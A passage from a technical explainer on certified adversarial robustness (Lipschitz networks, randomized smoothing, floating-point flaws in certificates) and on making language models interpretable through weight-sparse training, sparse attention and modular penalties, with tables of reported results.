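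Hu and colleagues trained a series of models on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1 to see how size helps. Each row of the table below doubles the number of parameters in the row above. The left side shows models enlarged by widening the layers, and the right side shows models enlarged by adding layers.

| Width, with 32 layers | Natural / certified | Layers, at width 2,048 | Natural / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
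| 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Extra depth stopped helping at around 64 layers, but each increase in width added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy. Among models with one billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best. At radius 1 on all 1,000 classes, widening the model from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy and only 0.8 points of natural accuracy. This is a smaller gain than the last steps of the sweep produced, but one step on a harder task is not enough to show that gains are slowing.

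### Small images and a different norm

The loss in accuracy looks much smaller on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with synthetic images, reached 92.7% natural accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 alone scores 95.2%, 2.5 points more, and one pretrained on a larger collection scores 97.9%. The synthetic images matter because large Lipschitz networks overfit small datasets. Without the extra images, making LipNeXt larger still raised natural accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

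These figures can't be set directly beside those for certified training, which usually limits the change to each colour value separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 0.43,$$

three times 36/255. Conversely, an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 covers a change to every value of only 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. It does let a single value change by 36 levels, which an $\ell_\infty$ certificate at 2/255 excludes. Neither guarantee implies the other.

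Hu and colleagues also report that the same LipNeXt model certifies 55.8% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255, which covers every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 1.95/255. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP certified about nine points more at 2/255, but its natural accuracy was about 14 points lower. LipNeXt's trade-off is therefore competitive even at a similar radius. It is unclear how much of this comes from the Lipschitz design, because LipNeXt is a far larger network and its training data included synthetic images.

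### Getting the guarantee from noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that responds gradually to changes in its input. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Two nearby images have almost identical distributions of noisy copies, so the votes for each label must be similar.

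Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how similar. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Among all classifiers with that $p$, the winning label loses votes fastest if the boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the change in the image. Moving the image a distance $d$ then lowers the probability to

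$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The label keeps its majority while this is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. A radius of 1 requires the label to receive about 97.7% of the votes.

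Brau and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. After smoothing, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the original network does. The noise sets this constant, so training doesn't have to restrict the weights. But noise also hides detail, and in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, natural accuracy fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

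For a neural network, researchers can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound on it. They typically accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same label, the bound on $p$ is about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.6 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 1.9.

Hu and colleagues object that a 0.1% failure rate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more samples. But when every vote agrees, the number of samples needed for a given radius grows only logarithmically as the permitted risk falls, so reducing the risk to one in a million only doubles the number of samples. Their objection to the amount of computing needed even at the 0.1% rate is stronger. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues' procedure, with up to 100,000 copies per image, would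 need over 1,500 GPU-hours to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 108 seconds each.

### Using an ordinary classifier

Randomised smoothing originally involved training the classifier on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before passing it to the classifier BEiT-large. Neither model needed further training. One denoising step worked better than the hundreds normally used to generate images, probably because each extra step adds noise and can destroy information about the original picture.

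The next table compares results on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.

| Method | Passes per image | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | up to 100,000 | 57% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 79% | 64% |

Carlini and colleagues' method lowered BEiT-large's natural accuracy by 11.5 points, about a quarter of what LipNeXt loses at this radius. It also certified more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. At a radius of 0.5, it lowered accuracy by 5.8 points and certified 71.1% of images. But each of the 10,000 passes runs a denoiser with 552 million parameters as well as the classifier, so the method reduces the accuracy loss and the need for specialised training but takes more computation to run.

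Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the method by fine-tuning the classifier on the noise patterns that the denoiser handles worst. Their classifier scored 64%, compared with 59% in their own run of Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned variant. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% has a standard error of almost five points and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

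The best amount of noise differs from image to image, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) trains a second smoothed network to choose it. On ImageNet, this system certified 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. A fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better at radius 1, with 52.4%, but certified nothing at radius 2. With the second network, certifying a CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 4090 graphics card took 22.6 seconds, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

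Several groups are trying to reduce the number of passes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and speeds up certification nearly tenfold. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, go further by weakening the guarantee. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, standard smoothing with 2,000 passes certified 56.1% of images correctly, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt at almost the same radius. Their method instead uses 50 passes to choose the label and one to decide whether to approve it. It approved 56% of inputs, while standard smoothing approved 70%.

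The substitute guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved with a label that an attacker has changed. If it approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved inputs could have changed labels. That may be acceptable for filtering a large stream of images, but it gives no assurance about any particular image.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Lipschitz certificates are deterministic in theory, but their proofs don't account for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that the bounds are not loose enough to absorb the resulting error. Murray targeted a certifier that had itself been formally verified and did its own calculations exactly, but the networks it certified ran in float32, a common 32-bit number format.

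For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter. At the standard radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million and then subtracting the million leaves zero. The altered network scored 98.33% on the test set, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3, and for 24 of those Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10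 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

The remedy is to bound the rounding error across the whole region and require the margin to exceed that bound as well. On MNIST, this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%, and each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the actual error with 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 27.52%. Running the network itself in 64-bit arithmetic removed the loss, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method could not certify any inputs.

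Murray tested small networks without convolutions, so these figures don't apply to LipNeXt. But Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt's reduced precision makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic used throughout training. Small errors can add up in a deep network. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 96 orthogonal matrices, and if each stretched some direction by 0.1%, the combined bound would be 1.10 and the certified radii would have to shrink by 9%. LiResNet has a related weakness. It estimates each layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Other methods approach from above, so their bound is valid whenever they stop.

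## What does it cost to force most of a language model's weights to zero?

Limiting how far each layer can stretch its input makes a network easier to verify, but no easier to understand. To make language models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections instead. Their weight-sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of equally good dense models, but need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. How much the smaller circuits help people understand the models depends on whether they match what the models really compute, and a later replication gives reasons to doubt that they do.

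Sparse weights should make a model less likely to spread a concept over many units. If ten units jointly represent a concept, every later unit that uses the concept needs ten connections. A model with few connections does better if it represents the concept in a single unit, which also makes superposition less likely.

### Training with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, which are values that every layer can read and add to. The training data is Python code written by versions of GPT-4.

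After each update by the AdamW optimizer, the training procedure keeps a fixed share of the weights in each matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because AdamW still updates it at the next step. The procedure keeps it if its absolute value is then among the largest in its matrix.

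Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and gradually increase weight sparsity over the first half of training, which helped substantially. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop responding. The models also have some activation sparsity, with at most a quarter of the units active at each location. Increasing activation sparsity further eventually worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size, though *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes it the main constraint.

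The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction based on the last token, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a simple meaning.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to measure how readable the models are. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it chooses whether "in" or a colon comes next in a loop, depending on whether the loop began with "for" or "while". In another, it chooses whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

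For each task, they search for the smallest circuit that can still do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A single neuron that reads one channel and writes to another therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

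The search leaves the weights unchanged and gives every node a switch that, when off, freezes the node at its average value. An optimizer adjusts the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. The target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Gao and colleagues tune this search separately for each model and task, with 256 runs each time, and report the geometric mean of the edge counts across all 20 tasks.

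Removing only a task's circuit from the model severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string with nine connections

The simplest published circuit is the quote-closing one described earlier, in which an attention head locates the opening mark and copies its type. Its inputs are two residual channels, one for double marks and one for single, and each feeds its own neuron in the first layer. The neurons write to two new channels, a quote detector and a type channel. The attention head then compares a constant query from the current position with a key at every earlier position. The keys come from the quote detector, so the head does not attend to the words in between.

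The table below accounts for every node and edge.

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels feed two neurons | 4 | 2 |
| Both neurons write to the detector and type channels | 2 | 4 |
| The attention head reads those channels as its key and value, and supplies a constant query | 5 | 2 |
| The head writes its result | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The type channel stores two features as a difference, like the single unit in the earlier example of superposition. The features never interfere here because no string opens with both marks.

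A second circuit closes a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If 2 of 10 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a single bracket. But 2 in 40 gives only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and dense models of similar capability also made the mistake with long lists.

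These examples are unusually clean. Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each, partly removing leftover nodes by hand. The neurons and attention channels in the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. In the scaling experiments, the average circuit had roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

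### The trade-off and how width changes it

In the scaling experiments mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues used models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Making a model sparser reduced the size of its circuits but raised its loss, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights reduced both.

Width helps because a wider model can place the same number of connections in more ways. If $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $N$ the total number, recording which weights are nonzero takes about $L_0 \log N$ bits, which grows with $N$. Each neuron in the wider model also has fewer connections, so there is less to trace.

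But the improvement requires more compute. Doubling a model's width quadruples the number of entries in most of its matrices, and ordinary hardware processes all of them, including the zeros. The wider models' advantage at a given number of nonzero weights therefore doesn't show that they are better for a given amount of compute.

Gao and colleagues also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training for longer didn't help, since it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers hope eventually to produce a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. That is about 12,000 times the number of nonzero weights in the largest model in the scaling experiments.

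### Why the models need so much compute

A compute multiplier of 100 to 1,000 corresponds to a loss roughly 32% to 51% higher under the earlier conversion, which comes from models of ordinary text. Gao and colleagues don't break their estimate down by cause, but their appendix describes the main causes.

Hardware is the largest obstacle. Calculations that skip zeros mostly can't use the fast block-multiplying part of an H100 chip. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the sparse calculation would be at best about 60 times faster than multiplying the full matrix, and fetching scattered numbers from memory reduces this speedup further. Based on peak speeds alone, skipping zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%.

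Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. For each matrix, a training step requires three multiplications of about the same size. One computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to the previous layer, and one computes how to change the weights. The first two involve the sparse weights, so they could skip zeros. The third multiplies two dense arrays, and its result helps determine which weights stay nonzero. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times faster. AdamW also stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. When Gao and colleagues discarded most of these averages, the models trained noticeably worse.

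They think some of these problems can be solved, for instance by estimating which weights will survive instead of working this out in full at each step. But they expect sparse models to stay less efficient than dense ones, even on purpose-built chips. A chip that can connect any input to any output needs extra wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

Training sparse models is also inefficient. Many neurons die during training, and the models spend a long time dense or nearly dense before reaching the target sparsity. Gao and colleagues also think their method is inefficient at searching for where to place the nonzero weights. This may be partly because a zeroed weight has to overtake a surviving one in magnitude in a single step. Better algorithms could reduce all of these problems.

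A rough calculation suggests that the constraint itself may require little extra compute, and that processing zeros could account for the whole estimate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a sparse model's weights is nonzero, and a dense model reaches the same loss after training on the same number of tokens. If the hardware processes every zero, the compute multiplier is the sparse model's total number of weights divided by the dense model's. At a multiplier of 1,000, the dense model has as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero weights. At a multiplier of 100, it has ten times as many. Each nonzero weight would therefore be worth between one and ten dense weights.

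This assumes that the full range applies to the sparsest models, which Gao and colleagues don't specify. If the multiplier were 1,000 for a model with 1 nonzero weight in 100, each nonzero weight would be worth only a tenth of a weight in a dense model. Still, the calculation is consistent with the finding from pruning research that sparse networks outperform dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights, and with the theoretical argument that removing superposition is inefficient mainly on hardware built for dense matrices.

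### Bridges to dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways around this inefficiency: developing more efficient training methods for interpretable models, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model to follow a dense one layer by layer.

They connect the two models with *bridges*, placed before each attention layer and each block of neurons. A bridge contains an encoder, which translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates it back. Training adds three goals to ordinary next-token prediction:

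- The translations should be accurate in both directions.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes.

Ideally, the prediction would remain accurate with any mixture of dense and sparse layers. But $L$ layers allow $2^L$ mixtures, so Gao and colleagues train only on those that switch between dense and sparse layers once.

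A researcher can then change one readable node in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In a four-layer sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a channel that tracked the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string with a double mark and shifted this channel towards its value for a single mark. After translation, the change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

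These experiments show that some directions in the dense model have the meaning the sparse model suggests, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Bridges also still require most of the compute, because someone has to train a sparse model. Gao and colleagues propose reducing this compute by training the bridged model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals.

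Researchers also hope that circuits found in sparse models will show them what to look for in dense ones. Sheng and Fu (2026) found this difficult to test in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short formal proofs, at five levels of sparsity from dense to 90%. They then compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from a 75% sparse one. The circuits shared many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between the heads' scores, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. The connections in the circuits overlapped little, sometimes close to the amount expected by chance. Someone could therefore use the same two models to argue either that sparse and dense models share circuits or that they don't.

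### Do the circuits match what the model does?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, instead of its average, and they found this much harder to pass. They still argue that using averages is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because freezing most of a network puts it in an unusual state, which should harm performance far more often than help it.

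A replication posted online in February 2026 challenges that argument. It trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

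The replication measured circuits by their number of nodes, which answers one possible objection to the original result. The objection is that counting edges favours sparse models even if their circuits have just as many nodes, because any group of nodes in a sparse model has few edges between them.

The author then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task took fewer nodes, about 10, but the result still suggests that a small, accurate circuit is weak evidence that the original model works that way.

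Pruning can produce such results because it searches for combinations of nodes to freeze. Freezing a node has side effects on the rest of the network. The unusual states this creates may be harmful on average, but the search can find nodes whose side effects happen to push the output in the right direction.

Even on the real tasks, the circuits sometimes worked differently from the full model. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. This worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on words other than names. Pruning also changed what other nodes represented, including one that was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the pruned circuit.

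The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, where the pronoun has to match the first. Pruning used sentences in which one name was male and the other female. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender.

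Part of the trouble comes from normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Removing most nodes shrinks the activity, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left, and a weak signal can determine the answer. Holding the scale at the full model's values made circuits much larger. The change made them generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

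The replication's author blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The circuits may also be less faithful than the originals, because the replication set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. But the 16-fold difference is in the size of pruned circuits, so it needs confirmation with a method that checks faithfulness. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because predictions based on it held in the full model.

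*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the apparent effect of sparsity on circuit size depends on how it is measured. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of an image classifier's weights after ordinary training, then extracted circuits for 100 classes. Zhang limited the amplification from normalisation and compared only circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes (15.6% to 15.9% of the total, compared with 15.0%). Without the limit on amplification, the pruned models could appear to have smaller circuits.

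Removing weights after training takes much less compute than sparse training, but in this case it didn't make the computation any simpler. Accuracy also fell from 83.7% to about 62% at 90% sparsity. Zhang suspects that a network can organise its computation around sparsity only if the weights are sparse during training. The experiment doesn't test this, since it includes no model trained that way.

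### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to check whether sparse models are more interpretable is to study individual weights instead of circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained on.

They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions, such as one that is true wherever the current word is "import" or "from". To test a description, they restore the weight only where the function is true and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then they restore it only where the function is false. If $r$ is the share recovered in the first case and $v$ the share in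 the second, the score is

$$\min(r,\; 1 - v).$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats, restoring it only where the description applies recovers 0.0008, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.0002. Then $r = 0.8$, $v = 0.2$ and the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. The description may apply to at most half of all positions, which rules out descriptions that succeed by covering nearly all of them.

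The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen. The stricter test averages the score over ten separate samples and requires that average to be clearly distinguishable from noise. The two story models come from the February replication.

| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
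| Story model, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives single-sample figures of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap.

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data, but their losses differ. Removing one weight from a dense model also usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure, so some of the gap may come from how computation is spread across the weights. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although sparse models did better with all four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

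Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some may have roles that the descriptions can't express, because the descriptions use only nearby tokens. One weight in the quote-closing circuit matters inside an open string. Descriptions based on only the current token scored no higher than −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when the descriptions could also use the previous eight tokens. The test identifies the inputs on which a weight matters, but working out what the weight does on those inputs still requires analyzing a circuit.

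## Can sparse attention and modular structure be had for less?

Forcing most of a language model's weights to zero takes at least 100 times the compute and requires training from scratch. Milder constraints reduce capability much less, and researchers can add some of them to an existing model. Sparse attention has worked best so far. The loss of a 7-billion-parameter model stayed within about 2% of the original when the model used fewer than one in 200 of its attention connections. Penalties that divide a network into modules also reduce capability only a little, at least in small networks, but there is little evidence that the modules make a network easier to understand.

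### Closing gates between tokens

At each position in a text, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position so far. A function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to average the value vectors from those positions. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every token receives at least a little information from every earlier one. Anyone tracing where a piece of information came from has to account for all these small contributions.

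Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give each connection, or edge, a gate that is either open or closed. For a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$, the gate is open with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}.$$

The head computes its softmax weights as usual and then multiplies each one by a gate that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The gate is open 99.3% of the time if $q_i \cdot k_j$ is 5, and 0.7% of the time if it is −5. If every gate at a position is closed, the head does nothing there. An ordinary head has to attend to something, and in GPT-2 the later heads put much of their attention on the token that marks the start of the text. This pattern almost disappeared from the later layers of the gated version.

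The gates use queries and keys that the model already computes, so training can start from the existing weights. It then looks for the fewest open gates that keep the loss $L$ at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau,$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. In practice, the training objective is the number of open gates plus $\lambda(L - \tau)$, and the procedure keeps adjusting $\lambda$. While the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and more gates close. If the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows until the model recovers. This happened about a quarter of the way through one run, when the loss suddenly jumped and the pressure to close gates eased by itself.

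| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training passages | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets, which were chosen in advance, so the finding is how few edges the models needed to reach them. Because Draye and colleagues report only one target for each model, the results don't show how many edges would have remained with no rise in loss.

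### Is the loss of capability really zero?

Draye and colleagues say their method makes attention sparse "without sacrificing performance", but OLMo's loss rose by 1.8%. Under the earlier conversion, that corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.3, or between 1.25 and 1.45 allowing for the 0.01 nats either way. If the loss floor of 1.857 nats from the same scaling study applied here, the multiplier would be closer to 1.9. For GPT-2, the simple conversion gives 1.1. These figures are only illustrative, because OLMo was trained on different text from the models behind the conversion. Even the highest is far below the multiplier of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models.

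The comparison may favor the sparse GPT-2, which received 1.2 million further training steps on OpenWebText, while the dense GPT-2 was used without further training. The same extra training would probably have improved the dense model too, widening the gap beyond 0.02 nats.

Short passages could also hide a loss of capability, because a model has less need to find distant information in 64 or 512 tokens than in the 2,048 that OLMo normally handles. On ordinary benchmarks, the sparse OLMo stayed close to the original. To look for such a loss in longer text, Draye and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens, and this time they gave the dense model the same 5 billion tokens of extra training. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges and reached a similar loss. It scored 91.9% and 92.2% on two tests of finding a fact buried in a long text, against 91.8% and 92.5% for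 the dense version. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, and it shows almost no loss of capability, but retrieving one planted fact requires few connections. A task that combines many parts of a long document would be harder with sparse attention.

Closing gates doesn't make the model faster. It still has to compare every query with every key to compute which gates are open, and the custom GPU code that Draye and colleagues wrote for this runs slightly slower than the standard code for dense attention.

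### How much simpler do the circuits get?

Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention, on the toy task of adding two-digit numbers. Both got the sums right, but the ordinary one spread information about each digit over all the positions. In the sparse one, the attention pattern visibly followed the school method of addition. Each digit of the answer first attended to the two digits it had to add, and in the next layer it attended to the carried digit, but only if there was one.

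For the language models, they looked for the smallest circuit behind each of several behaviours. In one task, the prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and the right answer is "John". In another, the prompt says that something lasted "from the year 1363 to 13" and the right answer is any continuation above 63. They replaced the activity of one head or edge at a time with its activity on an altered prompt, and ranked the heads or edges by how much this weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Then they kept only the top-ranked ones, froze the rest, and counted how many the model needed to retain 90% of its preference.

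The sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the dense ones, depending on the task. A large reduction is partly to be expected, because the sparse models start with about 230 to 450 times fewer active edges, and a closed gate cannot be part of a circuit. The number of heads needed is a stricter measure, because both versions have the same total number of heads. It fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 on the same tasks. In a separate example, copying a string of letters, it fell from 61 to 9. The remaining heads had a pattern that researchers already knew from other models, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

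Ranking components one at a time is less prone to the accidents that undermined some of the pruned circuits in weight-sparse models. But Draye and colleagues tried two ways of freezing components, at zero and at their average, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model.

The blocks of neurons between the attention layers (MLPs) stay as dense as before, with the same superposition. Draye and colleagues therefore still relied on post-hoc analysis to follow a computation through these blocks. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, an auxiliary network that approximates the output of the MLPs with a small number of active features, and traced how the features affect each other. Sparse attention made this tracing simpler and faster. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the prediction "small", compared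 with more than 40 in the dense model. The time to analyse one prompt fell from several hours to several minutes, because the software could skip the closed gates. But training a transcoder for OLMo-7B required more compute than they had, so they have this kind of evidence only for GPT-2.

The circuits also describe the sparse model and may not describe the dense model it came from. Of the heads that mattered most on two tasks, 40–50% were the same in the dense and sparse GPT-2. Among individual edges, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. The low overlap doesn't prove that the two models compute differently. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five small language models, varying only how common the copied tokens were, and found that circuits with different structures did the same computation. Still, someone explaining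 an existing model can't assume that its sparse version works the same way. This isn't a problem for a developer who is willing to use the sparse version instead.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to start from a trained language model as the method's main limitation. Starting from a trained model is also why the method takes so little compute. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a large model trained with gates from the start would develop simpler circuits.

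### Charging for long connections

Modularity constrains a network by grouping its units so that most connections stay within a group, rather than by reducing the number of connections everywhere. If each group did one identifiable job, people could study the groups separately.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took the idea from brains, where long connections use more energy and space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive. Leaving out a similar charge for the constants added at each neuron, the training loss is

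$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Suppose neighbouring layers are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.5 between two neurons directly opposite each other adds 0.05 to the sum. The same weight to a neuron 1.9 further along the layer adds 1.0, if distances add up as they do on a street grid. With the same distance for every pair, this would be an ordinary sparsity penalty.

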